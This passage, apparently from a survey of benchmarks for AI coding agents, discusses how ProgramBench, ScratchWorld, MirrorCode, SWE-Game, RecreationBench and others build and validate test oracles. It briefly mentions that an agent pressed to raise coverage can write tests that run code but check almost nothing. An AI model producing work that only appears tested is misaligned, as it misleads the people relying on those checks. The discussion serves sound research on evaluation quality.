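The same scripts graded the programs from both conditions by checking how the finished programs behaved, regardless of how the agent had built them. Errors in the scripts are unlikely to explain the gap, since the scripts would have had to fail dozens of correct programs in one condition and hardly any in the other. Running the programs also exposes faults that a screenshot can hide, such as a block that lies right next to a stack without snapping to it, which looks almost connected but never runs. The tests therefore support Zhang and colleagues' main conclusion that the models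 could work out most of the programs but usually couldn't assemble them on the screen.

The gap doesn't show why assembly failed, because the two conditions differ in what the agent receives as well as in how it acts. Zhang and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. The first had 60 tasks that each needed a single drag, and GPT-5 succeeded on its first attempt in 23.33% of them. When the researchers gave it the correct starting point, it picked up the right block almost every time but dropped it in a valid place only about 30% of the time. In the second, GPT-5 correctly answered 90.5% of 200 questions about screenshots, such as whether two blocks were connected. The researchers concluded that the models perceived the screen well enough and the main problem was placing blocks precisely.

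The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Reading a number on a block is easier than finding the small area where another block will snap to it, so a model could do well on the questions and still have a poor sense of position. The interface also contributed to the failures. Agents often picked a destination by its number in the list, which dropped the block at the centre of the target, often outside the area where blocks connect. The list still helped overall. GPT-5 solved four of 24 tasks with it in a trial, and two without it.

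A ScratchWorld task requires changes to about nine blocks on average, so small errors add up quickly. An agent that placed each block correctly 80% of the time would get nine in a row right only 13% of the time, unless it noticed and fixed its mistakes. The results by category fit this explanation. With mouse and keyboard, the best agents repaired 40% of the buggy programs, which usually needed few drags, but no agent completed any task that involved adding a feature.

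These results date from February 2026, and newer models have replaced all the leading ones in the study. Wang and colleagues later tested some of those newer models on 105 software repairs in *CUA-SWE*. GPT-6-Astra succeeded on average 59.9% of the time when it could operate the running application through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and about 11% when it could only edit code and run commands. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because agents in *CUA-SWE* write code as text and most of the gain came from tasks that required information from the application's screen. But a model that gains this much from using a screen would probably score well above 14% on ScratchWorld.

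### Where a test can look

ScratchWorld's scripts read the state of the VM, but a test can observe a program in several other places. Where a test observes the program affects which faults it can find and how much freedom it leaves the agent.

| Where the test looks | What it reveals | What it costs | What it ties the program to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output and exit code | Printed results and reported errors | Very little | Wording and format of the output |
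| Files and databases | What the program has stored | Little, if the format is known | File names and data formats |
| Page structure or accessibility tree | Text, controls and their labels | A running browser | Labels and types of control |
| Internal state | Exact positions, scores and settings | Access to the running program | Names and meanings of variables |
| Pixels | What the user sees | Drawing the screen and judging the image | Layout, colours and timing |

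Printed output suits command-line tools because text is most of what the user gets. Comparing that output lets *ProgramBench* test programs written in any language. The exit code is useful but not sufficient, since a program can print a wrong result and still exit with a success code. Printed output reveals almost nothing about an application with windows and buttons.

Files show whether the program saved its work and in what form. To check a task about settings in the VS Code editor, *ProSoftArena* reads the configuration file and looks for the right colour theme and auto-save option. For some tasks, its scripts save the work before collecting the file. That is reasonable if the task is to edit a document, but in a test of whether an application saves automatically, it would hide a failure to save.

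The browser stores a web page's structure as a tree of headings, text and buttons. The accessibility tree is a simplified version for screen readers that lists each control's type and name. A test can search the accessibility tree for "a button named Add", which works with any page design as long as the button has that name. An item in either tree may still be hidden from the user because another element covers it, so *WebRISE* combines checks on the page's structure with checks on its appearance. Games often draw everything on a canvas, which is a single element, so the browser has no separate entry for the player or the score.

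For such programs, internal state is much more precise. In one kind of *CUA-SWE* task, the agent sees only a picture of the game board, while the test reads the board's contents directly from the program. The test's author must know where the program keeps its data, which is easy when agents repair an existing game and hard when they write a new one. ScratchWorld handles this by specifying names in the request. For example, a task about a balloon game tells the agent to create a variable called "score", which the test then reads.

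*WorldCoder-Bench* requires each program to report its state, including coordinates, speeds and counters, in an object with a fixed format. The agent receives the format but not the test's planned actions or pass thresholds. The method's weakness is that the test relies on the program's own report, so a program could report that a ball is resting on the floor while drawing it halfway through the floor. This is less of a problem in Scratch, because the VM draws each sprite using the same coordinates that the test reads.

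Pixels are the only direct evidence of what appears on the screen, and in some tasks a picture is what the agent was asked to produce. *ProSoftArena* grades image editing in Photoshop by averaging the squared differences between the agent's picture and the expected one, and passes the result if the average is below a threshold. For most programs, though, many different pictures would be acceptable. *Model-based Testing of Scratch Programs* (2022) points out that correct Scratch programs can differ in both appearance and timing, so exact checks on either will reject some of them. *Raven* (2026), which uses video to assess Scratch programs, argues that writing Whisker tests takes considerable technical skill because teachers have to specify timing, positions and program state precisely.

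A test can also watch the messages that a browser sends to a server, but this ties the test to one way of doing the task. *WebArena Verified* checks some tasks by looking for a particular request from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that calls the website's programming interface instead of using the browser. This agent could make the right change to the site and still fail such a check. The paper therefore uses the original WebArena's checks for tasks that the benchmark had graded by the answer or the state of the site.

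A test can often avoid depending on a program's internals by using the program a little more. To check whether the to-do list saves its tasks, a script can reload the page and look for "buy milk" again. This works whether the task is in a database, a file or the browser's own storage. A script that opened the database directly would have to be written for the database the agent chose and the way the agent arranged the data.

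## Where the expected behaviour comes from

A script that reloads the page and looks for "buy milk" gives the right verdict only if a to-do list is supposed to keep its tasks. If that expectation is wrong, the verdict is wrong too, however carefully the harness builds and runs the program. Test authors usually get the expected behaviour, or oracle, in one of four ways. They write the expected results themselves, reuse tests that a software project already has, ask a language model to derive them from a specification, or record what an existing program does.

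### Tests from people, old projects and models

Writing tests by hand takes the most work from skilled people, but it lets them decide which behaviour matters and which is incidental. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a benchmark in which people wrote both the problems and the tests. Hand-written suites tend to be small because the labour is expensive (HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem), and they miss whatever their authors didn't think of.

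Tests can also contradict the instructions they come with. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work for agents, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests checked for Spark SQL, a different dialect. The maintainers rewrote that task and changed 27 others. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that after these changes, agents solved several tasks that none had solved before.

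Tests from a project's history take much less work to obtain. When developers fix a bug, they often add a test for it. A benchmark maker can give an agent the bug report and the software as it was before the fix, then grade the result with the developers' test. But the developers wrote that test to suit their own fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives an example involving pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. The task is to make the diagrams show the type of each value. The tests import a function by a name that the task description doesn't give, so a solution that does the same work under another name fails with an import error before the tests check anything.

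The problem is worse when the agent builds a whole program. Yang and colleagues found that 141 of the 200 projects in ProgramBench had tests, but nearly all of the tests were unit tests, which call functions inside the source code. A candidate written in another language doesn't have those functions. Commit0, an earlier benchmark, avoids this problem by deleting the contents of the functions in 54 Python libraries, keeping their names, and having the agent fill in the code. The original tests then work, but the agent no longer designs the program.

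A language model can draft tests for a program that nobody has built yet. For ScratchWorld, Zhang and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, write test scripts from the finished task descriptions, and experts then reviewed the scripts. This takes much less human time than writing every script by hand, but the tests can only check what the description covers.

Descriptions often leave out much of what a program does. The introductory documentation for gomplate, a command-line tool that fills in text templates, gives three examples, one of which multiplies 6 by 7. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program also has a large library of functions for lists, mathematics, networking and cryptography, each with its own rules and error messages. A model that drafted tests from those three examples would have to skip most of the library or guess, and any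 test based on a wrong guess would fail a correct program.

The expected behaviour can come from running a reference program. A candidate passes if it gives the same result as the reference when run with the same command-line options and input text. Recording thousands of reference results takes little human effort, but the method requires a finished program to copy, which most people who ask for new software don't have.

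Taking the expected behaviour from a reference program also makes that program's bugs part of the expected behaviour. If the documentation describes a list sorted by date but the reference sorts it by name, a candidate that follows the documentation fails. That is reasonable if the task is to copy the reference exactly, but not if the user wanted a good program.

### How ProgramBench records a program

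Yang and colleagues began with open-source projects that compile into a program a user can run from the command line. Most are written in Rust, Go, C or C++, and they range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The researchers left out programs that can't work offline, such as a chess client that finds its opponents on a website.

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 then prepared each project, with a spending limit of $3 per run. It compiled the program, wrote the tests, and then removed anything in the documentation that revealed the program's inner workings. The agents that later attempt the task also get test files they would struggle to make themselves, such as images or spreadsheets.

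While writing tests, the agent could read the source code and the project's existing tests. It ran the program with many inputs and turned what it observed into assertions. It also copied existing tests that operate the program from outside, which make up 20.5% of the final suite. The agent then measured line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing, and wrote more tests for the lines that had not run. It repeated this until coverage reached a target.

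Agents wrote far more tests when they received coverage feedback. A single request for a comprehensive suite produced an average of 27.8 tests per program, and six separate requests, for areas such as help text and configuration, produced 51.7. With coverage feedback, the median was about 750. The finished benchmark has 248,853 tests, or roughly 1,240 per program, and the smallest suite has 224. If one run per project was enough, the tests cost at most $600 in total under the spending limit, or about a quarter of a cent each.

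Coverage has an obvious gap as a target, because a line counts as covered even if no assertion depends on what it does. An agent under pressure to raise coverage can therefore write tests that run a lot of code and check almost nothing. Yang and colleagues added an automatic checker that scans each test for about 20 weak patterns and sends offending tests back to the agent for revision. These are simplified versions of assertions that it caught:

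| Assertion | Why a faulty program can pass |
|---|---|
| After a request for help, the exit code is 0 | The help text can be wrong or missing |
| The output starts with `gcc -c` or `clang -c` | The reference prints only one of them |
| The output contains `*` | Many wrong outputs contain an asterisk too |
| The output is structured data with something in it, but the test ignores all errors | The test can never fail |

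Finally, the researchers removed every test that the reference program did not pass consistently and every test that a dummy program passed. The dummy does none of the real program's work, so a test it can pass is useless.

The checker's rules are rough. One published test for DuckDB, a database program, loads a table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200. It asks for the names of people with values above 150, then checks that the output contains "Bob" and not "Alice". A faulty DuckDB that printed Bob's whole row instead of just his name would pass. The checker is supposed to flag any match on text shorter than 15 characters, which includes "Bob", so a flag evidently doesn't always lead to a stricter test.

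The checker can also flag good tests. Another published example, for the compression tool zstd, looks only at exit codes, which the checker treats as a serious weakness. The test compresses a file and runs zstd to verify it, then changes one byte and verifies it again. The program has to report success the first time and an error the second. This is still a strong test, because a program that always returns the same exit code fails it.

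### How good the recorded tests are

Yang and colleagues measured line coverage in 100 projects. Their generated suites covered 79.7% of lines on average, and the projects' own suites covered 56.8%. But many of the projects' own suites consist of unit tests for selected parts of the code, and their developers may never have meant them to exercise the whole program.

The comparison is fairer for the twelve projects that had a dedicated suite testing the finished program from outside. On these, the generated suites covered 62.16% on average and the developers' suites 66.11%. The real gap may be smaller, because the twelve figures Yang and colleagues list for the generated suites average 64.5%. The two suites differed much more on some individual projects. For Atlas, a tool for managing databases, the generated suite covered 54% and the developers' suite 28%. For Typst, a typesetting program,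 the figures were 66% and 85%. The agent was supposed to copy existing tests of this kind, so for Typst it must have missed some or been unable to use them.

The evidence on assertions is more encouraging. Without the checker and the trial runs on the reference and dummy programs, the dummy passed an average of 18.5% of a program's tests. With them it passed 3.7%, and the researchers then deleted the tests it still passed, which affected 24 programs. Four leading models also scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the tests written under the stricter process, and their ranking stayed the same.

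A test that rejects the dummy may still accept a program that does its main job badly. The benchmark's cmatrix program fills a terminal window with falling characters. According to the blog post *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, most of its tests check command-line options, and the few that concern the animation only check that something happened. A candidate that handled the options correctly could score very high even if its animation were ugly or broken. Coverage would not reveal the problem, because the drawing code runs during the tests even if none of them check the picture.

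cmatrix was also the first ProgramBench task that a model solved completely, as Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks 2* notes. Lenient tests may have helped, but there are other explanations. The program is small, and models may remember its source code. In one of four attempts that the blogger ran with a DeepSeek model, the new code named cmatrix's original authors at the top.

The blogger also asks whether it matters which model wrote the tests. A model that overlooks an edge case when writing tests might overlook the same one when building a program, which would favour Claude models on tests written by Claude. Coverage feedback and copied tests should reduce any such advantage, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. A fairly inexpensive check would be to have a different company's model write a second set of tests for some of the programs.

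### Trying the tests on programs with known verdicts

The reference serves as a known-good program and the dummy as a known-bad one. A test that the reference fails would produce false rejects, and a test that the dummy passes may produce false accepts.

ProgramBench discards tests that the reference program itself failed, and lists them in its files with the reason "gold_fail". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* counted 79 such tests for a single program, about 10% of its total, and took this as a sign that the tests don't measure correctness.

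The discarded tests don't count towards any score, and removing them protects correct candidates. In this benchmark the reference program's behaviour is correct by definition, so a test that the reference fails must contain a wrong expectation or depend on something that changes from run to run, such as the time of day. Keeping it would mean failing perfect copies. The 79 discarded tests suggest that the agent made a fair number of mistakes, and the behaviour they were meant to check may now go unchecked, but this doesn't make the remaining tests wrong.

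Some bad tests got through the filter. bencalvert04 adapted ProgramBench to another evaluation harness, Harbor, and included an option to grade the reference program as if an agent had submitted it. According to the documentation, the reference program's average score will be slightly below 100%, partly because some tests are flaky. An agent that made a perfect copy could also lose marks.

Other faults appear only with candidates that are partly right. The benchmark's release notes, facebookresearch's *Releases*, record that version 1.0.2 dropped about 30 tests that hung when the candidate was incorrect. The reference program had passed those tests, and a dummy that exits immediately wouldn't have made them hang either.

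ScratchWorld's scripts likewise had to pass a correct project built by experts and fail a broken one. For the 20 repair tasks, Zhang and colleagues used the buggy project the agent starts with as the broken one. This works well because that project contains the fault the agent has to fix, and a script that fails it will also fail an agent that changes nothing.

For the other 63 tasks, they removed blocks, so a script could pass this check and still accept a reply that disappears after a tenth of a second. Mutation testing, a more demanding check, makes many small changes to a correct program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and counts how many the tests catch.

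In ScratchWorld, passing one correct project is also weaker evidence that a test is right than it is in ProgramBench. ProgramBench defines correct behaviour by a single program, so a test that agrees with that program has the right expected result. A Scratch task has many correct solutions, so a script that passes the experts' version can still reject another, such as the one in which the Stage asks the question. The testers would need several correct projects built in different ways to find such errors.

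### Undocumented commands

A recorded test can be accurate but unfair if the agent had no reasonable way of knowing about the behaviour. Yang and colleagues argue that this rarely happens in ProgramBench, because the agent has the program and can find any tested behaviour by running the same command. They therefore count every consistent, observable detail as part of the task. They tried to separate meaningful behaviour from accidents of implementation but found the distinction too subjective. For example, whether the eighth decimal place matters depends on what the number is used for, such as steering a satellite.

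The researchers looked for tests that might be unfair. Five programs, including a calculator and a molecular simulator, could plausibly produce output that depends on how an implementation rounds numbers, but they found no test that checked such output. They also report that no test for any of the 200 programs uses an option or subcommand missing from the documentation.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* disputes this last finding. It reports that the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, use two subcommands that appear nowhere in the material the agent receives. The post calls these subcommands `hrum` and `kfreq`, and says the agent that wrote the tests knew they were undocumented.

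One counterexample refutes a claim of zero, so either the audit missed these tests or the two sides disagree about what counts as documentation. Searching the seqtk tests for the two names and checking whether the program's help text lists them should settle it. The post's account is plausible because the way ProgramBench makes its tests encourages this error. The test-writing agent can read the source code and has to find lines that no test has run yet, such as those of an undocumented subcommand. The building agent never sees the source code and has no reason to suspect that the subcommand exists.

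An agent could in principle find it by trying every five-letter name in lower case. There are 26<sup>5</sup>, or about 11.9 million, and a script that tried 1,000 per second would get through them in 3.3 hours, within the six that ProgramBench allows. But Yang and colleagues say that the benchmark should not encourage blind search, and that testing a feature with no visible trace would penalize agents unfairly.

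It is unclear whether the faulty seqtk tests have been corrected. Version 1.1.0 of the benchmark ignores "flaky and otherwise unsuitable tests", according to facebookresearch, but the release notes don't list them. If the faulty seqtk tests still count, an otherwise perfect copy of seqtk would fail the task, which would lower the highest all-pass rate an agent could realistically reach by half a percentage point. The effect on the average test pass rate would be much smaller. The post documents only this program, so it doesn't support the suggestion in its title that the whole benchmark is impossible.

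Agents also lose many tests on behaviour that they could have found, or had already found. In *SpecFirst*, Chen and colleagues describe an agent rebuilding gomplate that obtained a complete list of its function groups in the fourth step. The agent left out six of them and failed 126 tests as a result. The researchers then had a separate agent explore each program and write a detailed specification before the building agent started. Across all 200 programs, this raised four models' test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3%. The gains came from behaviour that agents could discover using the program and documentation they already had.

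The LessWrong post suggests testing only what an agent can reasonably find and giving more weight to important features. It also proposes checking whether other software that depends on the program still works, much as Carlini's compiler had to build Linux. Such software uses common features heavily and undocumented ones rarely, so this check would give features roughly the right weight. The check would not help with a program like cmatrix, which other software is unlikely to use, and a failed build can be hard to trace to a particular fault.

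### Showing agents some of the tests

*MirrorCode* deals with the problem by letting agents see part of the test suite. The research organization Epoch AI developed this benchmark with METR, which evaluates AI models. The benchmark has 25 command-line programs, including interpreters and tools for compression, cryptography and biology. The agent's task is the same as in ProgramBench.

The tests come from the programs' own suites, from real-world data and from inputs that a language model helped generate. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI holds back 34% of them on average and gives the agent the rest, along with a tool for running them at any time.

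The agent learns from the visible tests which behaviour it has to reproduce. Suppose five tests use an undocumented subcommand, and a random 34% of all tests are hidden. The chance that all five are hidden is 0.34<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.5%, so the agent would almost certainly see the subcommand in use. If only one test used it, that test would have a 34% chance of being hidden, so the agent could still be tested unfairly on rare features it has not seen.

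The choice of programs also matters. Yang and colleagues report that MirrorCode's developers examined four programs by hand for an early version and kept to ones that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild under similar conditions. Yang and colleagues decided against this for a benchmark of 200 programs, partly because it takes judgement and time.

MirrorCode compares everything the two programs print, including error messages, and requires an exact match, so it doesn't need a checker that looks for weak assertions. A DuckDB copy that printed Bob's whole row would fail. A single wrong character also counts as a failure. The best copies of gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command for changing dates, so under MirrorCode's rules they did not solve the task, although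 Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect.

This strict comparison is defensible because the agent can run gotree and see exactly what it prints. An agent that has only a written request for a new program cannot look up the expected wording, and a test that required the exact wording would reject many programs that do what the user asked.

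## Writing tests when many different programs would be correct

A test script must specify which function to call, which button to press or which option to type, and where to find the result. When the task is to copy an existing program, the original determines these details. A copy of gotree, for example, must accept the same commands as gotree. A request for a new program usually leaves them open, so two agents can both do what the user asked and still produce programs that no single simple script can test.

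### Two booking pages

Suppose a bicycle repair shop asks for a web page where customers can book a one-hour repair between 9:00 and 17:00, and no two customers can book the same hour. One agent builds a form with a field labelled "Date", a list labelled "Time" and a button labelled "Book". Another builds a calendar where clicking a day shows the free hours as buttons, and clicking an hour opens a small window with a "Confirm" button.

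A test author who pictures a form might write this script:

```
type "2027-03-15" into the field labelled "Date"
choose "10:00" from the list labelled "Time"
press the button labelled "Book"
check that the page shows "Booking confirmed"
repeat the first three steps as a second customer
check that the page shows "already booked"
```

The form passes if it uses these two messages. The calendar fails at the first line because it has no "Date" field, so the script never makes a booking. Adding alternative labels would not be enough, because the calendar stops offering 10:00 once somebody has booked it and so never shows an "already booked" message. Removing the hour is a sensible way to prevent double bookings, but the last check would reject it.

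The script depends on three labels and two messages. If a correct page had an independent 80% chance of matching each one, only 33% of correct pages would pass.

### Telling the agent which handles to provide

The most direct remedy is an interface contract, a part of the request that fixes the names and formats the tests will use. The shop could make the script fair by requiring the three labels and the two messages. But this contract also rules out the calendar, which may be the better design, and takes away part of the agent's job, working out how customers should make a booking. The contract also gives hints, since an agent that has to display "already booked" is unlikely to forget about double bookings.

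A contract restricts agents less if it covers only what the test has to read. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses such a contract for video games. Its 247 tasks come from 41 finished games made with Godot, a game engine (software that draws the scene, moves objects and detects collisions). In about half of the tasks, agents build or complete a game. One agent may name the player's object "Hero" and another "Body2", so under the contract, each agent tags that object `gb_player`, tags dangerous objects `gb_hazard`, and declares where the game stores values such as health. Agents can otherwise arrange the code and the objects as they like.

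The evaluator adds its own measuring code to a copy of the game. To test a row of spikes, it makes the player touch an object tagged as a hazard, then checks that the player loses health or dies, as the task requires. The agent supplies only the tags, while the evaluator controls the checks and the expected results.

For longer tests, the evaluator takes key presses that complete part of the reference game and replays them in the new game. It gives no credit if the new game reaches the same goal without any input. The replay keeps the reference game's timing, so a good game could fail because its character moves slightly slower and misses a jump. Agents also submit their own sequences of key presses to demonstrate features. These suit the new game's timing, but the agent chooses which features to show.

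Chen and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels for behaviours in 100 games that agents had built. The executable checks reached a balanced accuracy of 92.59%, which is the average of their accuracy on working behaviours and on broken ones. A model that judged videos of the games reached 78.41%, so its error rate was about three times as high. These averages don't show how the errors divide between false accepts and false rejects.

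Agents can also break a contract while building a program that works. In *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), agents must submit input recordings that the harness can replay, because a model grades video of the replay. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often ignored this requirement, so many of its games built successfully but had no valid recording to grade. Failing these games is fair if following instructions is part of the task, but graders learn little about the games' quality.

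A contract may also make the test rely on what the program reports about itself, as in *WorldCoder-Bench*. *GameEngineBench* (2026) therefore separates tests that read the engine's state from tests that read state the generated program exposes. In a Godot game, the engine stores the positions of objects, but health is usually a variable in the agent's code. If the agent declares the wrong variable, a working game can fail the test.

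### Finding controls without a contract

Without a contract, a test can rely only on the request and on conventions that most programs share. One approach is to test the program at its outer boundary, where users and other software interact with it. If the shop wants its bookings as a standard calendar file, a script can read that file whichever booking page produced it. ProgramBench does the same with printed output. But a request often specifies very little at this boundary. The booking page's boundary is a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, and the request doesn't specify where anything should appear on the screen.

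A script could search the accessibility tree, the browser's list of controls for screen readers, for any button whose name contains "book", "reserve" or "confirm". This would find the final button on both pages, but it could also find the wrong control, such as "Booking history". The script would also fail a page that works with a mouse if the agent made a plain piece of the page respond to clicks without marking it as a button. A blind customer's screen reader would miss that button too, so the failure is a false reject only if the page did not have to be accessible.

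In *HTMLCure*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote tests without a contract for a large and varied set of requests. Their benchmark, HTMLBench-400, has 400 requests for self-contained web pages such as tools, games and charts, and 338 of them call for interaction. Each of its 6,000 tests is a fixed sequence of actions and checks, such as clicking, typing, resizing the window and confirming that something is visible. A test may rely only on what the request supports and the browser can observe. It must not depend on variable names, a particular framework, or class names, which developers attach to parts of a page mainly for styling. The tests average fewer than three steps, so they need fewer handles but cannot go as far into a page.

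The best model in that paper, which Wu and colleagues trained on repaired web pages, passed 45.2% of the tests, and GPT-5.4 passed 42.7%. In *WebWorld*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a later model that raised the best overall score from 50.6 to 52.7 out of 100 but passed fewer of the tests, 43.2%. The overall score weights some tests more than others and includes other measures, such as a model's rating of the design.

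Models' scores on HTMLBench differ surprisingly little. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, passed 35.4% of the tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 39.8%. On MiniAppBench, where a testing agent does the grading, the same two models scored 48.2 and 86.3. Many HTMLBench tests may require details that a correct page need not have, and so fail nearly every page. Alternatively, the testing agent may score polished pages too highly. Running the 6,000 HTMLBench tests on pages that people had confirmed to be correct would help to settle this. The quality checks that Wu and colleagues describe look for errors in the files, duplicated evidence and shallow visual checks, so they would not reveal a test that requires too much.

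### Checking rules that every correct program obeys

The two booking pages share no labels or messages, but both must follow the same rules. After one customer books 10:00, nobody else can book that hour, the other hours stay free, and the booking is still there after a reload. A test can try to book the same hour twice and then count the bookings. If there is exactly one, the page passes, whether it showed an error or stopped offering the hour.

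This removes the need to predict the wording of a result, but the script still has to make the bookings and count them. Rules therefore work best where something else already determines how a test can operate the program. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had agents add or rebuild one mechanism in each of 72 Godot projects. The existing project and the written task define the interface, so the tests can call the new code.

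The researchers accepted a mechanism only if they could define its correct behavior as a single right value, a permitted order of events, or a quantity that must stay constant. The evaluator checks the rules at every tick (one update of the game's simulation) because checking only at the end could miss a character that passes through a wall and still arrives in the right place.

In one task, a character must climb low steps from any direction but not taller obstacles. The agent can run an example in which the character approaches a step from one side, but in one of the hidden scenarios it approaches from the other side, with a wall further along the path. The benchmark varies the numbers in 403 scenarios to produce 1,451 test cases. The best agent solved 52.78% of the tasks, and in 74.3% of the failed scenarios the game ran but broke a required rule.

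The researchers also checked that the tests didn't favour one design. For every task, the tests had to accept two correct implementations that were written differently but had the same observable behaviour. They also had to reject a naive implementation and several mutants, each with one required ability removed. This guards against rejecting correct programs better than ScratchWorld's trial on a single correct project, although two implementations are still a small sample of the possible designs. A version of the evaluator built without the mutants passed some incorrect submissions.

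Wang and colleagues used plausible wrong repairs for the same purpose in CUA-SWE. In one task, clearing an appointment date should remove it, but typing an invalid date should leave the previous one in place. The tests had to reject a repair that removed the date in both cases.

Many requirements can't be turned into rules like these. Che and colleagues kept 72 of about 200 initial ideas and rejected any mechanism whose correctness depended on how it looked or felt. A booking page can satisfy every rule and still be unpleasant to use. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GameAnything* that scripted replays and checks of predefined behaviour reveal little about what a game is like to play, so they add an agent that explores the game freely.

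### RecreationBench: rebuilding a running application

Rules also can't determine exact results, such as the percentages a chart should display. A reference program can, and the agent may still be free to build its copy differently if the tests can operate both. *RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Alibaba, applied this approach to applications with graphical interfaces. Its benchmark, RecreationBench, has 250 tasks, 50 each for Ubuntu (a version of Linux), macOS, Windows, Android and the web. The agent operates a running application and has up to 20 hours to write its own version. It can't see the original source code, except on the web, where the browser has to download the page's code to display it. On desktop tasks, the agent can choose its own tools, while the Android and web tasks prescribe some of them.

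An AI agent first explored each reference application and listed its features, the action that triggers each one and the visible response. It could read the source code to discover features, but the expected results had to come from the running program. For desktop and Android applications, other agents then wrote tests in six areas, including calculations and text. The process for websites was similar but used different categories.

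The tests find controls through each system's accessibility interface. On a website, for example, a test looks for the link named "Pricing" and ignores its class name and address. An agent that rebuilds the site honestly may choose different class names, so a test that depended on them would reward agents for copying the original page's code.

Each test carries out a series of actions and then makes a state check, a visual check, or both. A state check reads text, values or the condition of a control through the accessibility interface. A visual check takes a screenshot at the same point and uses a vision model to judge whether a written statement about it is true.

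For the Windows program Logbert, one test opens a log file with five information messages, three errors and two debugging messages, then selects the "Statistic" tab. The state check reads the labels and requires 50%, 30% and 20%. The visual check is whether the screen shows a pie chart with three slices in those proportions and the right legend. For the Android calculator Arity, a test types `x^2`. The state check confirms that a graph has replaced the numerical result, but a program that drew a straight line would pass it. The visual check is whether the screen shows a U-shaped curve.

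The researchers ran every proposed test on a fresh copy of the reference and repaired or discarded those that failed or gave unstable results. Human reviewers then inspected each remaining test and a record of its run for unclear or incorrect expectations. The researchers then froze the suite so that every candidate is graded with the same tests. About 94% of the tests check the result of an action rather than just whether a control is present, and 41% require one exact result.

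For websites, the researchers also ran the scripted tests on several models' rebuilds and removed the tests that every rebuild passed. This makes the benchmark better at distinguishing between models, but a website score of 60% doesn't show that 60% of the site's behaviour works, because the easiest tests are gone.

None of these steps runs the tests on a second program known to be correct, which GameLogicBench does. The tests could therefore fail a faithful copy built with a different toolkit, the software library that draws windows and buttons, because two toolkits can describe the same control differently in the accessibility interface. Agents often change the toolkit. When the original Ubuntu or macOS application used web technology, 75% of the rebuilt versions used the system's own toolkit instead. How often the tests fail a faithful copy for this reason is unknown. Some rebuilt applications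 passed every state check, so at least those suites can accept an independently written program.

RecreationWorld, the wider framework, uses the same method to select training data. A model attempted to rebuild other applications, and the researchers kept 35,000 attempts that scored highly on behavioural tests. Two models trained on records of these attempts improved on five other benchmarks, by up to 17.9 percentage points. The gains are relative to each model's first measured checkpoint, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from selecting attempts with tests.

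### State scores and visual scores for the same programs

RecreationBench reports scores for the two kinds of check separately, so they can be compared on the same programs. The overall score is the average of the two. The last column gives the share of applications whose rebuilt version passed every state check.

| Model | State checks passed | Visual checks passed | All state checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
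| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 57.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.0% | 42.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 43.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 39.0% | 34.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 35.5% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.4% | 29.8% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.1% | 30.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 26.3% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.9% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.2% | 9.1% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra leads with 58.1% overall, but it passed every state check on only seven of the 250 applications. A typical rebuilt program therefore reproduces much of the tested behaviour but can't fully replace the original.

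State checks and visual checks rank the models almost identically overall, but both are needed because they can disagree about which model is better on a single platform. On website rebuilds, Grok 4.6 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 18 points on state checks (45.5% to 27.2%), while GPT-5.6 Sol won by 12 points on visual checks (43.5% to 31.6%).

Individual applications can differ even more. A rebuilt version of Plus Plus Battery, an Android app, passed 100% of its visual checks but only 55.1% of its state checks. State checks can miss problems too. Two versions of another Android app, ConnectYou, both passed about 41% of the state checks, but one passed 61.3% of the visual checks and the other 45.2%. GLM-5.3, which could not see images in this setup, built the weaker version. It left out a warning symbol and a large illustration, which the state checks could not detect.

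The two scores are also less independent than they look, because one missing handle can lower both. If a test can't find a button, it may never reach the point where it should take a screenshot, and a missing screenshot counts as a failed visual check. The visual checks also follow a series of actions, so their agreement with the state checks doesn't support grading an application from a picture of its opening screen.

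### Structure is easier to reproduce than behaviour

Bai and colleagues compared the pass rates of different types of state check for four models. On the desktop systems and Android, checks of an interface's structure, such as its main windows and controls, had the highest pass rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and platform. The type with the lowest pass rate always involved buttons, calculations or other interactions, and it passed 9 to 34 percentage points less often than structure checks. On websites, the pass rate was 28 to 37 percentage points higher for checks of fixed content than for checks of interaction.

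In a rebuilt version of the Ubuntu program PhotoCollage, for example, when a user rearranged the photos, rotated one, and then pressed Undo, the arrangement was restored but the photo stayed rotated. The agent noticed this during its own testing and edited the code.

Part of the gap could come from the tests. A test needs one handle to confirm that a button exists but several to open a menu, fill in a window and read a result, and a mismatch at any of them fails the test. Bai and colleagues also caution that the categories contain different checks and sometimes cover different applications.

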